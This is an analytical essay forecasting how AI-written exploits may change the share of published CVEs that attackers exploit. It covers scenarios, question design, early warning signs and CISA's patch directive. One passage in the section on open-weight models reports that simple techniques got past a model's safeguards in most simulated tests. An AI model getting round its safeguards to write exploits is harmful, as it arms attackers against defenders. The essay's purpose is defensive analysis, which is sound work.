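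Gamblin's revised model predicted 5,499 CVEs for August, about half the 10,740 that Google counted. The model used exponential smoothing, which extends recent levels and trends into the future and gives the newest data the most weight. Gamblin trained it on daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 and warned that it assumed organisations would keep publishing CVEs as they had been.

Gamblin had a good explanation for the growth up to April. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, published 4,313 CVEs in the first four months, up from 785 a year earlier, because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws that previously had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Because such backlogs run out, Gamblin thought the yearly total could be lower than his forecast. He also expected AI-assisted code review to become important in the second half of the year, but his model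 could not predict that from past data.

Software makers then began to publish far more flaws in their own products. Microsoft's monthly releases averaged about 100 vulnerabilities before June, but contained 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Cisco Talos counts reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Even the September projection of 96,000 CVEs for the year was too low. More than 67,000 had already appeared by then, so it allowed for only about 29,000 more in the rest of the year, a slower pace than in August.

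Surges in CVE numbers can also end abruptly. According to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026), the number of CVEs jumped by more than 6,000 in 2021, and people expected more growth in 2022, but the total fell by 591. A single issuer can make a visible difference too. Patchstack, a security firm that specialises in WordPress, published 43% fewer CVEs in early 2026 than a year earlier.

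These errors carry over to the exploited share. The table shows the share that each forecast of published CVEs would have implied for 2026 if the number of exploited CVEs, about 1,050, had been known.

| Source of the CVE total | Published CVEs in 2026 | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's median, February | 59,427 | 1.8% |
| FIRST's revision, June | About 66,000 | 1.6% |
| Projection cited by CISA, September | 96,000 | 1.1% |
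| Estimate from the autumn pace | About 120,000 | 0.9% |

Even a perfect forecast of attackers' behaviour would have given a share twice as high as the likely result, and would have implied that the share had hardly changed since 2025.

It is therefore better to forecast the two numbers separately and then divide them. The exploited count has grown much more steadily, by 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, and is on course to grow by about 19% in 2026. Some of that steadiness may arise because the people who report attacks can investigate only so many, but it makes forecasting easier either way.

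Chance also has little effect on a yearly total of that size. If attacks on different CVEs were independent, a forecast of 1,050 would usually be within about 65 of the result. Campaigns that use several flaws at once make the true margin wider. The forecast for the number of CVEs published needs a much wider range, with more room above the central estimate than below it. The upper end of FIRST's interval for 2026 was almost four times the lower end, and the final total will probably still be slightly above the upper end.

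The choice of forecasting method matters less than whether the future resembles the past. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that the time-series models that failed on single vulnerabilities can work well for overall totals. In 2026 there was plenty of data on the totals, but the forecasts failed because AI changed how companies search their code.

### What if AI wrote exploits for half of all CVEs?

A simple calculation leads to a very high forecast for the share. Mosk's four collections of public exploit code cover 16,801 CVEs, about 5% of all published CVEs, and his two catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities list 5,718. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.34, so attackers appear to use about a third of the flaws that have an exploit.

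Laboratory tests suggest that AI can write exploits for roughly half of the flaws it tries. If usable exploits existed for 50% of CVEs instead of 5%, and attackers still used a third of them, the exploited share would reach about 17%. In a year with 120,000 CVEs, that would be about 20,000 exploited vulnerabilities.

The 0.34 is the weak part of this calculation. It is the number of exploited CVEs divided by the number with public code, but many exploited CVEs are not on the public-code list. If only about half are, as in the data from 2009 to 2018, attackers use about 17% of the flaws with public code, not 34%.

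Even 17% is too high a rate for the additional flaws, because researchers already write exploits for the flaws attackers are most likely to want, and AI would extend them to the ones people had passed over. The rate is already lower when researchers search more widely for exploits. By the end of 2025, attackers had used at most about 4% of that year's CVEs for which Condon and colleagues found public code or exploit details, although that figure will rise as more attacks come to light.

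Poireault reports that attackers had used only about 1% of AI-found flaws by mid-2026, which suggests a still lower rate.

The next table shows how the exploited share would change from its 2025 level of 1.8% if AI provided exploits for another 45% of CVEs. The rows differ only in the fraction of these additional exploits that attackers use.

| Attackers use this fraction of the additional exploits | Basis | Exploited share |
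|---|---|---|
| 34% | Ratio of Mosk's two lists | 17% |
| 17% | Same ratio, if half of exploited CVEs lack public code | 9.5% |
| 4% | Upper limit for 2025 CVEs with code or exploit details | 3.6% |
| 1% | Attacks on AI-found flaws | 2.3% |
| 0% | Attackers have no spare capacity | 1.8% |

The number of CVEs with public exploits has not risen tenfold so far. VulnCheck's researchers review new exploit code and technical write-ups and keep the useful ones. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that they had accepted or reviewed more than 17,800 by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. At that rate, the annual total would grow by about 40%, much less than the growth in CVEs. When the team rejects a code repository, the most common reason is that it contains no exploit code. The number of private exploits could be growing faster.

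Every row in the table also assumes that the number of published CVEs stays the same. If it rose to 96,000 in a later year and attackers' capacity stayed at the 884 flaws they used in 2025, the exploited share would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%.

Such a limit is plausible as long as people are needed for the rest of an attack, because attackers may then replace an old exploit with a better one instead of using more exploits. The limit would weaken if AI took over that work too.

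### Four scenarios for a year with 120,000 CVEs

The scenarios below are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. They all use VulnCheck's list and the likely 2026 total of 120,000 CVEs. They assume that organisations would have published 48,000 of these without the surge, and that the surge added the other 72,000.

| Scenario | Assumption | Exploited CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity | Attackers use as many CVEs as in 2025 | 884 | 0.7% |
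| Slow growth | They use 1.8% of the 48,000 and about 0.2% of the added 72,000 | 1,050 | 0.9% |
| Equal appeal | They use 1.8% of all 120,000 | 2,200 | 1.8% |
| Cheap exploits | Equal appeal, and AI provides exploits for another 45% of CVEs, of which attackers use 4% | 4,400 | 3.6% |

The slow-growth scenario reproduces the projected numbers for 2026. It implies that attackers used about one in 430 of the added flaws, compared with one in 54 of the flaws published in 2025. Even that share may be too high. Attackers might have used just as many flaws without the surge, because the exploited count was already growing by 15% to 20% a year.

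In the cheap-exploits scenario, attackers would start to use about 365 CVEs a month, nearly four times as many as in July and August 2026. This increase would be a very large change for defenders, although more than 96% of CVEs would still have no recorded attack.

The exploited share depends mostly on what fraction of the additional exploits attackers use. If AI could write exploits for 40% of CVEs, the share in the last scenario would be 3.2%, and at 70% it would be 4.4%. Most of the laboratory results fall between 40% and 70%. But if attackers used 17% of the additional exploits instead of 4%, the share would be 9.5%, and at 1% it would be 2.3%. Better tests of AI's ability to write exploits would therefore improve the forecast much less than better evidence of what attackers do with those exploits.

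The number of published CVEs affects the exploited share most when attackers have a fixed capacity. If they exploit 884 CVEs, the share would be 0.9% with 96,000 published and 0.5% with 180,000, the full-year total at the autumn pace. In the equal-appeal scenario, the number published doesn't affect the share, because attackers use the same fraction however many flaws there are.

The period ratio could rise later because attackers take more than a year to exploit some flaws. More than a third of the CVEs that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in 2025 had been public for over a year. If attackers first exploit some of the 2026 flaws in 2027 or 2028, those flaws will add to the exploited count in the later years but to the published count in 2026. If publications stop growing in the meantime, the ratio will go up. That rise would reflect attackers catching up with old flaws, not a greater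 chance that they will use a new one.

### Who expects what

Most people who have published a view expect the share to stay flat or fall. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the Asia-Pacific internet registry's summary of FIRST's June update, reports that the forecasters saw far more CVEs but little change in the number of dangerous ones. They defined the dangerous group as the CVEs in CISA's catalogue plus those with an EPSS score above 10%. If that group stays the same size while the total doubles, its share halves.

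Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also expect the share to fall, for a reason that does not depend on attackers being short of time. If three or four kinds of software run on 90% of the world's machines, one exploit for each can threaten nearly all of those machines, so an attacker gains little from the next hundred exploits. However, the two researchers accept that AI could quickly change the economics of writing exploits. Their argument is also weaker for criminals who look for small, poorly defended targets and for spies who need to get into a particular system.

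Kelli Vanderlee of Google told Greig that the use of AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities would keep increasing in the short to medium term. This doesn't contradict FIRST, because Vanderlee was talking about the amount of AI-assisted activity, not the exploited share. Google Threat Intelligence Group's figures for 2026 show that the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose while the share hardly changed.

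Cisco Talos expects the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through old code, Hinton reports. Its researchers found that published CVEs had risen by 105% in a year and CISA's additions to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 37%, so the ratio of additions to CVEs fell by a third. They stress that "Disclosure does not equal weaponization". Microsoft's figures support them. When it released its fixes, attackers were known to have exploited only three of the 975 flaws in September and one of the 1,415 in October, though those counts will grow.

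If Talos is right about disclosures, the exploited share could rise without any change in attackers' behaviour, because disclosures would fall as defenders ran out of easy flaws to find. In February, FIRST's median forecast for 2027 was 51,018 CVEs. If publications fell to that number and attackers again used about 1,050, the share would be 2.1%, higher than in 2025. Such a steep drop looks unlikely while organisations are publishing 15,000 CVEs a month.

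Researchers have long disagreed about whether software vulnerabilities will run out. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a study of the operating system OpenBSD in which researchers found fewer and fewer of the original flaws over seven and a half years, which suggests that a careful search can use up the supply. Another study, of two web server programs, found a roughly constant rate of discovery, which is consistent with an unlimited supply.

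Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos described a program that produces new vulnerable code each time it runs, which proves that software as a whole can contain infinitely many flaws. But they point out that people may still find and fix every flaw in one well-made program. Talos could therefore be right about the products the large firms are searching now, while the total keeps growing as AI moves on to other software and developers write new code.

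Published numerical forecasts are scarce and cover only part of the question. *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, by the security company Trend Micro, projects 290 to 300 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 and about 66,000 published CVEs, a ratio of about 0.45%. By 27 November CISA had added 324, according to KBY Technologies. At that rate it will add about 357 in the year, or 0.3% of 120,000 published CVEs. The projection would then be about a fifth too low for exploited CVEs and nearly half too low for published ones, so the share it implied would be too high.

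Gamblin made a more detailed forecast for the two issuers behind the early growth. He expected GitHub to publish 7,773 CVEs between May and December 2026, of which 47, or 0.6%, would be in CISA's catalogue or have an EPSS score above 10%. For VulnCheck he expected 3,027 CVEs and 22 such cases, or 0.7%. An EPSS score is itself a prediction, so his forecast covers predicted exploitation as well as known exploitation.

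Gamblin's forecast also shows that a forecast can look accurate against CISA's list but be well off against VulnCheck's. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded attacks on 34 vulnerabilities whose CVE entries it had published itself. That is more than Gamblin expected in eight months, because his definition leaves out attacks on vulnerabilities that CISA does not list and EPSS does not score highly.

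### How to write a question that can be settled

Nobody could settle a question such as "Will AI push the share of exploited vulnerabilities above 5% by 2028?", because the share depends on how exploitation is counted. The sensors behind EPSS had recorded attempts on about 6% of all CVEs years ago, before AI could write good exploits. By CISA's catalogue, the share is far below 1%. It would also be hard to tell whether AI caused a rise, because catalogues of attacks seldom record whether an attacker used it.

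A better question fixes the catalogue, the group of CVEs, the time each of them has to be exploited, and the day on which someone checks the answer:

> What percentage of the CVEs published from 1 January to 31 March 2027 will be listed in either CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue on 31 July 2027 with a first known exploitation date no later than 90 days after publication?

This follows Mosk's method, so a forecaster can compare the answer with his figure of just over 1% for CVEs published between January 2024 and March 2026. The 90 days end on 29 June for the last CVEs in the group. Checking on 31 July allows another month for reports of earlier attacks to arrive.

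The counting rules should be set in advance. Attacks that began before publication should count, because they counted in the baseline. If both catalogues list a vulnerability, the earlier date should apply. The number of published CVEs should come from the official CVE List, excluding entries their issuers have withdrawn by 31 July. The choice of source matters because published totals for 2025 range from 48,174 to 49,972.

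Catalogue dates can also mislead. CISA records the day it added a vulnerability, which may be long after the first attack, whereas VulnCheck records the first public report. Zero Day Clock dates each vulnerability by when a catalogue first listed it, so its numbers are not conclusive evidence of how soon attacks began.

The threshold needs as much care as the wording. At the autumn pace, organisations would publish about 45,000 CVEs in the first quarter of 2027. At the old rate of about 40 a month, attackers would use about 120 of them within 90 days. The table shows the exploited share for different combinations of these two rates.

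| Exploited within 90 days | 30,000 published | 45,000 published | 60,000 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, as before | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 240, twice as many | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 450, almost four times as many | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

At the current pace, the share will exceed 1% only if the number of quickly exploited vulnerabilities almost quadruples. Someone who expects that number to double should answer no when asked whether the share will exceed 1%. It is more informative to ask for a probability for each of several ranges, such as below 0.25%, 0.25% to 0.5%, 0.5% to 1%, and above 1%.

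A second question should be about the number of exploited CVEs in the same group, since that number could double while the share falls. A third could cover only CVEs from organisations that were already issuing them in 2025, so that newcomers don't change the result. It would not remove the effect of established companies such as Microsoft and Oracle publishing far more flaws than before.

No wording can entirely remove the effect of better detection, but whoever settles the question can publish the number of exploited CVEs from each source alongside the total, so forecasters can see whether a single new source produced an increase.

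Questions about CVEs also leave out flaws that never get a CVE number. FIRST's forecasters expect more of these as people use AI to write small single-task programs, according to APNIC. An attack on such a program would not be counted among the exploited CVEs, nor would its flaw be counted in the total, so a forecaster interested in the total harm from AI-written exploits would need a separate question about break-ins.

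## Which signs would show a rise early?

The earliest signs of a rise would also be the easiest to misread. An AI model may be able to write an exploit months before anyone attacks with it, and many such exploits will never be used in an attack. A count of exploited vulnerabilities is a more direct measure, but it takes months to complete.

The table lists seven signs in the order in which they would probably move. The thresholds in the last column are rough.

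| Sign | When it would move | How easily it misleads | Reading that would count as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What open-weight models can exploit | Months before attacks | Very easily, because ability is not use | Cheap, reliable exploits for Chrome or for network devices |
| Honeypot detections | Hours to days after disclosure | Easily, because more decoys catch more | About 95 newly attacked CVEs in a half-year on the same decoys, up from 61 |
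| Attacker groups per flaw | Days to weeks after disclosure | Easily, because famous flaws attract everyone | Several groups within a week, repeatedly, on flaws with no public exploit code |
| Observed against predicted exploitation | One to two months after publication | Moderately | Twice the usual ratio for two months, under one EPSS version |
| Attacks on flaws with low scores or few exposed systems | One to three months after publication | Moderately, because the numbers are small | Twice as many as the scores predict |
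| CVEs exploited within 31 days | One to two months after the half-year ends | Less than the others | About 260 in a half-year, up from 200 |
| Old CVEs attacked for the first time | After the half-year ends | Easily, when someone searches old records | About 200 in a half-year, up from 148 |

### Tests of open-weight models

Almost any attacker can get the exploits that an open-weight model can write. The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test these models, as do Epoch AI and Anthropic. They often report how many months earlier a closed model had the same ability.

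CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. That four-month lag matches AISI's result on its short tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM 5.3, but Epoch AI uses different tests, so the larger gap doesn't mean that open-weight models are falling further behind.

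According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), GLM 5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But CAISI also rated GLM 5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and Epoch AI used it to attack six Firefox releases successfully.

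This sign has therefore already changed, although tests can't show how many attackers use the model. The next change to look for is success against targets that have resisted so far, such as Chrome. Reliable exploits for routers and firewalls would probably raise the exploited share more. Greig reports that about 14% of the vulnerabilities that Google counted as exploited between January and August 2026 were in network-edge and security appliances.

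### Decoys and attacker groups

Honeypots can record an attack within hours of a flaw's disclosure. VulnCheck recorded 495 vulnerabilities as newly exploited in the first half of 2026, and its canaries detected attacks on 61 of them. Garrity gives no matching figure for earlier half-years, so the 61 is a baseline for later comparisons.

Organisations that run decoys or pool attack data are often the first to report that a vulnerability is being exploited. CrowdSec was first for 64 of the 495 vulnerabilities, Shadowserver for 57 and VulnCheck itself for 37, together about a third. CISA was first for only 19, so a forecaster who waits for its catalogue will see most changes late.

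The number of attacker groups exploiting each flaw would rise if more groups could write or obtain exploits quickly. Google and other security companies report this number case by case, but no organisation appears to publish an average. Google's clearest case from 2026 is the BeyondTrust flaw, which six groups exploited within a week of disclosure.

That case is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups similar flaws attracted in earlier years. Groups can copy published exploit code, so several groups attacking within a week would be a stronger sign if no code were public. Each group would then have had to write its own exploit or get one privately. Security companies also define groups differently, so only counts from the same company are comparable.

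### Observed against predicted exploitation

EPSS scores can help separate a rise in attacks from a rise in published CVEs. The sum of the scores is the predicted number of exploited CVEs. The ratio of the number that sensors observe to this prediction should stay close to 1 as long as attackers behave as they have in the past.

Suppose organisations publish 10,000 CVEs in a month, a little under the figure for August 2026, and their average EPSS score is 0.2%. The scores predict 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 exploited CVEs. If sensors record attacks on 40, the ratio of recorded to predicted is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. With independent attacks, chance would usually give between 11 and 29, so 40 would be strong evidence that attackers were using more flaws than EPSS predicted. If organisations then published 20,000 similar CVEs and attackers used 80, the ratio would still be 2. Unlike the exploited share, it doesn't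 fall just because more low-risk flaws come out.

The scores are public, but the sensor records belong to the companies that collect them. Outsiders would have to count catalogue entries instead, and there are far fewer of those than sensor records. If the catalogues normally listed 8 flaws for every 20 that the scores predicted, the usual ratio would be 0.4, and a rise to 0.8 would mean that listings had doubled relative to the prediction.

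No organisation appears to publish the ratio regularly. Empirical Security found that exploited vulnerabilities grew more slowly than disclosures in 2026, which gives no sign of a high ratio but does not measure it.

The ratio could be near 1 even during a surge if forecasters use later scores, because a flaw's score tends to rise once attacks on it begin. They should instead take each CVE's first score and count the attacks over the following 30 days.

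A new EPSS version can also change the ratio even if attackers' behavior stays the same. If a new version gave the same 10,000 CVEs an average score of 0.4%, it would predict 40 exploited CVEs, and the ratio would drop from 2 to 1. New sensors can raise the ratio. If they detected attacks on 60 CVEs instead of 40 while the old version still predicted 20, the ratio would rise to 3. Version 5 came out between May and July 2026, so ratios from those two months are not comparable.

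The newest readings are too low because some exploited CVEs are labeled late. If the signatures for 15 of the 40 exploited CVEs arrived after the count, the first reading would be 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25, and it would later rise to 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Comparing every month at the same age, such as 60 days after its last CVE, removes most of this error.

A flood of AI-written exploit code could also hide a rise, because it would inflate the predictions and push the ratio down.

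### Unusual targets and old flaws

If cheap exploits lead attackers to less promising flaws, attacks on flaws with low scores should increase. In a group of 5,000 CVEs with an average score of 0.2%, attackers should normally exploit about ten in a month. Chance alone would produce twenty or more in fewer than one month out of 200.

Counting exposed systems is another way to spot a move to smaller targets. Companies that scan the internet can estimate how many machines run a vulnerable product. Garrity used VulnCheck's scans to find which flaws first exploited in early 2026 still had vulnerable machines online. If the typical newly exploited flaw affected fewer and fewer reachable machines, attackers would probably be moving to smaller targets. But scans miss machines inside company networks, so a widely used internal program may look rare.

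No one appears to publish either measure regularly, but indirect evidence from 2026 shows little change. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates below high-risk was 8.3 a month, the same as in 2025. VulnCheck found that attackers moved fastest on security tools, developer tools, device management systems and desktop applications, probably because so many companies use them and they give wide access.

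Attackers could also use AI to work through the hundreds of thousands of older CVEs that nobody is known to have exploited. VulnCheck would then record more first attacks on CVEs that had been public for over a year. A surge of new publications can't hide this increase, because the new CVEs don't join the older group until a year later. VulnCheck recorded an average of 160 of these first attacks per half-year in 2025 and 148 in the first half of 2026. The small fall could easily be chance.

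This count can jump when someone searches old records, as VulnCheck did with Shadowserver's data in 2025, because attacks from years ago then appear as new evidence. It also misses old flaws that had no CVE number until someone noticed the attacks, because they enter the records as newly published.

### How large must a rise be?

The number of CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication is the best single sign in VulnCheck's data. The count was about 200 in the first half of 2026, similar to earlier half-years and large enough for a useful comparison.

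Such counts vary by chance even when attackers behave as before. If attacks on different CVEs are independent, a count's standard deviation (its typical random variation) is about its square root, or 14 for a count of 200. The difference between two half-year counts varies more because both counts vary. For counts of 200 and 240, the standard deviation of the difference is about √(200 + 240), or 21.

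A rise in the count from 200 to 240 is 40 ÷ √440, or 1.9 times the typical variation. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, up or down, about once in 18 comparisons, so a forecaster could not be confident that anything had changed. A rise to 260 is 60 ÷ √460, or 2.8 times the typical variation, which chance would produce only about once in 200 comparisons.

Some campaigns use several flaws at once, so exploited CVEs come in clusters. If attackers always used flaws in pairs, 200 exploited CVEs would be 100 separate events, and the typical variation in the count would be 20 instead of 14. The next table shows how many exploited CVEs are needed for the rise to exceed what chance would produce in 19 out of 20 comparisons.

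| Length of count | Usual number | Needed if attacks are independent | Needed if attackers use flaws in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 33 | 51 | 60 |
| Three months | 100 | 130 | 144 |
| Six months | 200 | 242 | 260 |
| One year | 400 | 458 | 483 |

A monthly count of exploited CVEs would give the earliest warning, but it would have to rise by more than half before anyone could be sure of the increase. A yearly count can show a rise of 15%, but only after the year is over. For a six-month count, the threshold for detecting a rise is 242 exploited CVEs, but averaging three earlier half-years gives a steadier baseline and lowers the threshold to about 230.

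Nobody knows how strong the clustering is. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that sightings of a single vulnerability sometimes varied more than independent events would and sometimes less. VulnCheck's half-year counts of 196, 194 and about 200 are closer together than would usually happen by chance, which suggests that clustering has been weak or that limits on reporting keep the counts steady.

Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities has already risen by more than chance would explain. It reached 141 in the first eight months of 2026, when the 2025 rate would have produced about 85. The total doesn't show whether attackers exploited more vulnerabilities or Google got better at detecting attacks.

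July to December 2026 will be the first half-year that falls mostly after the release of GLM 5.3. The last 31-day window for that half-year closes on 31 January 2027, and some evidence will arrive later.

### False alarms

New reporting sources are the most likely cause of a false alarm. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were each the first to report that some flaw had been exploited. Another source as productive as CrowdSec could raise a 31-day count from 200 to about 230 without any change in what attackers do. The EU's new reporting duty may also bring more attacks to light in the same half-year that GLM 5.3 could first have a visible effect. VulnCheck could check for this by repeating the count using only sources that were already reporting a year earlier.

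Additional honeypots cause a similar problem. VulnCheck decides which vulnerable products to put online as canaries, and each new product lets it detect attacks on another flaw. A fair comparison would include only the products that were online in both periods.

Assigning CVE numbers in bulk can also raise the count, as it probably did for WordPress add-ons from 2024. Patchstack and Wordfence, two of the firms that number those flaws, were the first to report 90 (18%) of the 495 vulnerabilities in early 2026. Counting website add-ons separately would show whether a rise came mainly from them.

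Errors in the data can also look like a surge. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recommend checking for missing days, duplicate reports and extreme spikes before fitting any model. A single famous flaw can generate a huge number of sightings, so a forecaster estimating the share of flaws that attackers use should count exploited flaws, not attacks.

### Missed alarms

A real rise could also go unnoticed. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of a defence that detects 70% of exploit attempts and misses the rest. It will appear from its own logs to stop nearly everything, because the attacks it missed are not recorded there. Honeypots and network sensors have the same problem. An exploit that AI writes for one attacker may not match any known signature, so the attacks that matter most here may be the hardest to detect.

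Evidence also arrives late. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day figures may change as investigators discover past incidents. If a fifth of the early attacks in some half-year came to light only after VulnCheck's count, a rise from the usual 200 exploited CVEs to 250 would not show up at first. Repeating the count six months later would reveal the rise, but too late for an early warning.

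The share of vulnerabilities that attackers use can fall even as they use more of them, if the number published grows faster. At the pace of autumn 2026, organisations would publish about 90,000 CVEs in six months. If attackers used 260 of them within 31 days, the share would be 0.3%, compared with 0.8% for 2025, although attackers would be using about a third more flaws. The number of published flaws was already growing before AI tools became good at finding them. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to CISA figures that Greig quotes.

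### What to do about a warning

Defenders can't simply fix everything faster. Shaffer and Voicu report that organisations have historically fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their vulnerabilities each month. At those rates, a company with 1,000 open flaws would fix 66 to 271 in a month. A warning is therefore most useful for deciding what to fix first, and how priorities should change depends on which sign appears.

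Progress in open-weight models is a reason for software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. If attackers start using many flaws with low EPSS scores, a low score would no longer be a good reason for security teams to wait. A rise in first attacks on old CVEs would make it more urgent to replace equipment that no longer gets updates. CISA issued BOD 26-02, a directive on such equipment at the edge of networks, in the first half of 2026.

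CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, of 10 June 2026, is the clearest example of a government preparing for faster attacks. CISA (2026) said it issued the directive partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The directive replaced two older ones, including the 2021 order that created the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

According to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, agencies set each deadline by answering four yes-or-no questions:

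- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would the attack give them full control?

A federal agency's answers to four yes-or-no questions determine whether it has three, 14 or 60 days to patch a flaw, or can wait until the system's next major upgrade. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that an exposed flaw that attackers can automate and that gives full control can get a three-day deadline even before it is in the catalogue. Agencies can therefore act on the features that make a flaw attractive to attackers before there is a known victim.

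Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and must follow the new deadlines from 7 December, according to FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP lets cloud providers first make a flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to attack automatically, which may remove the need for an urgent full patch.

CISA had already set a similarly short deadline in October. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws and that agencies had until Thursday to install the fixes. That was eight days after PHP released them and twelve days after Amazon recorded the first known attempt. CISA acted while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*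 (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the deadline could not protect agencies from attacks that came before the fix, which is why they also need the check for earlier break-ins.

The directive would be harder to follow if attacks really increased. By late November 2026, CISA was adding about one vulnerability a day to its catalogue. If that rate doubled, agencies would have to handle about two a day, many with short deadlines. AI might also make most attacks easy to automate, and then the third question would no longer separate urgent flaws from the rest.

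The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. It does not apply directly to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that run government systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. CISA recommends the same approach to other organisations but can't require it. Many of the flaws that attackers use are in website add-ons and home routers, whose owners often have no security team to meet a deadline.
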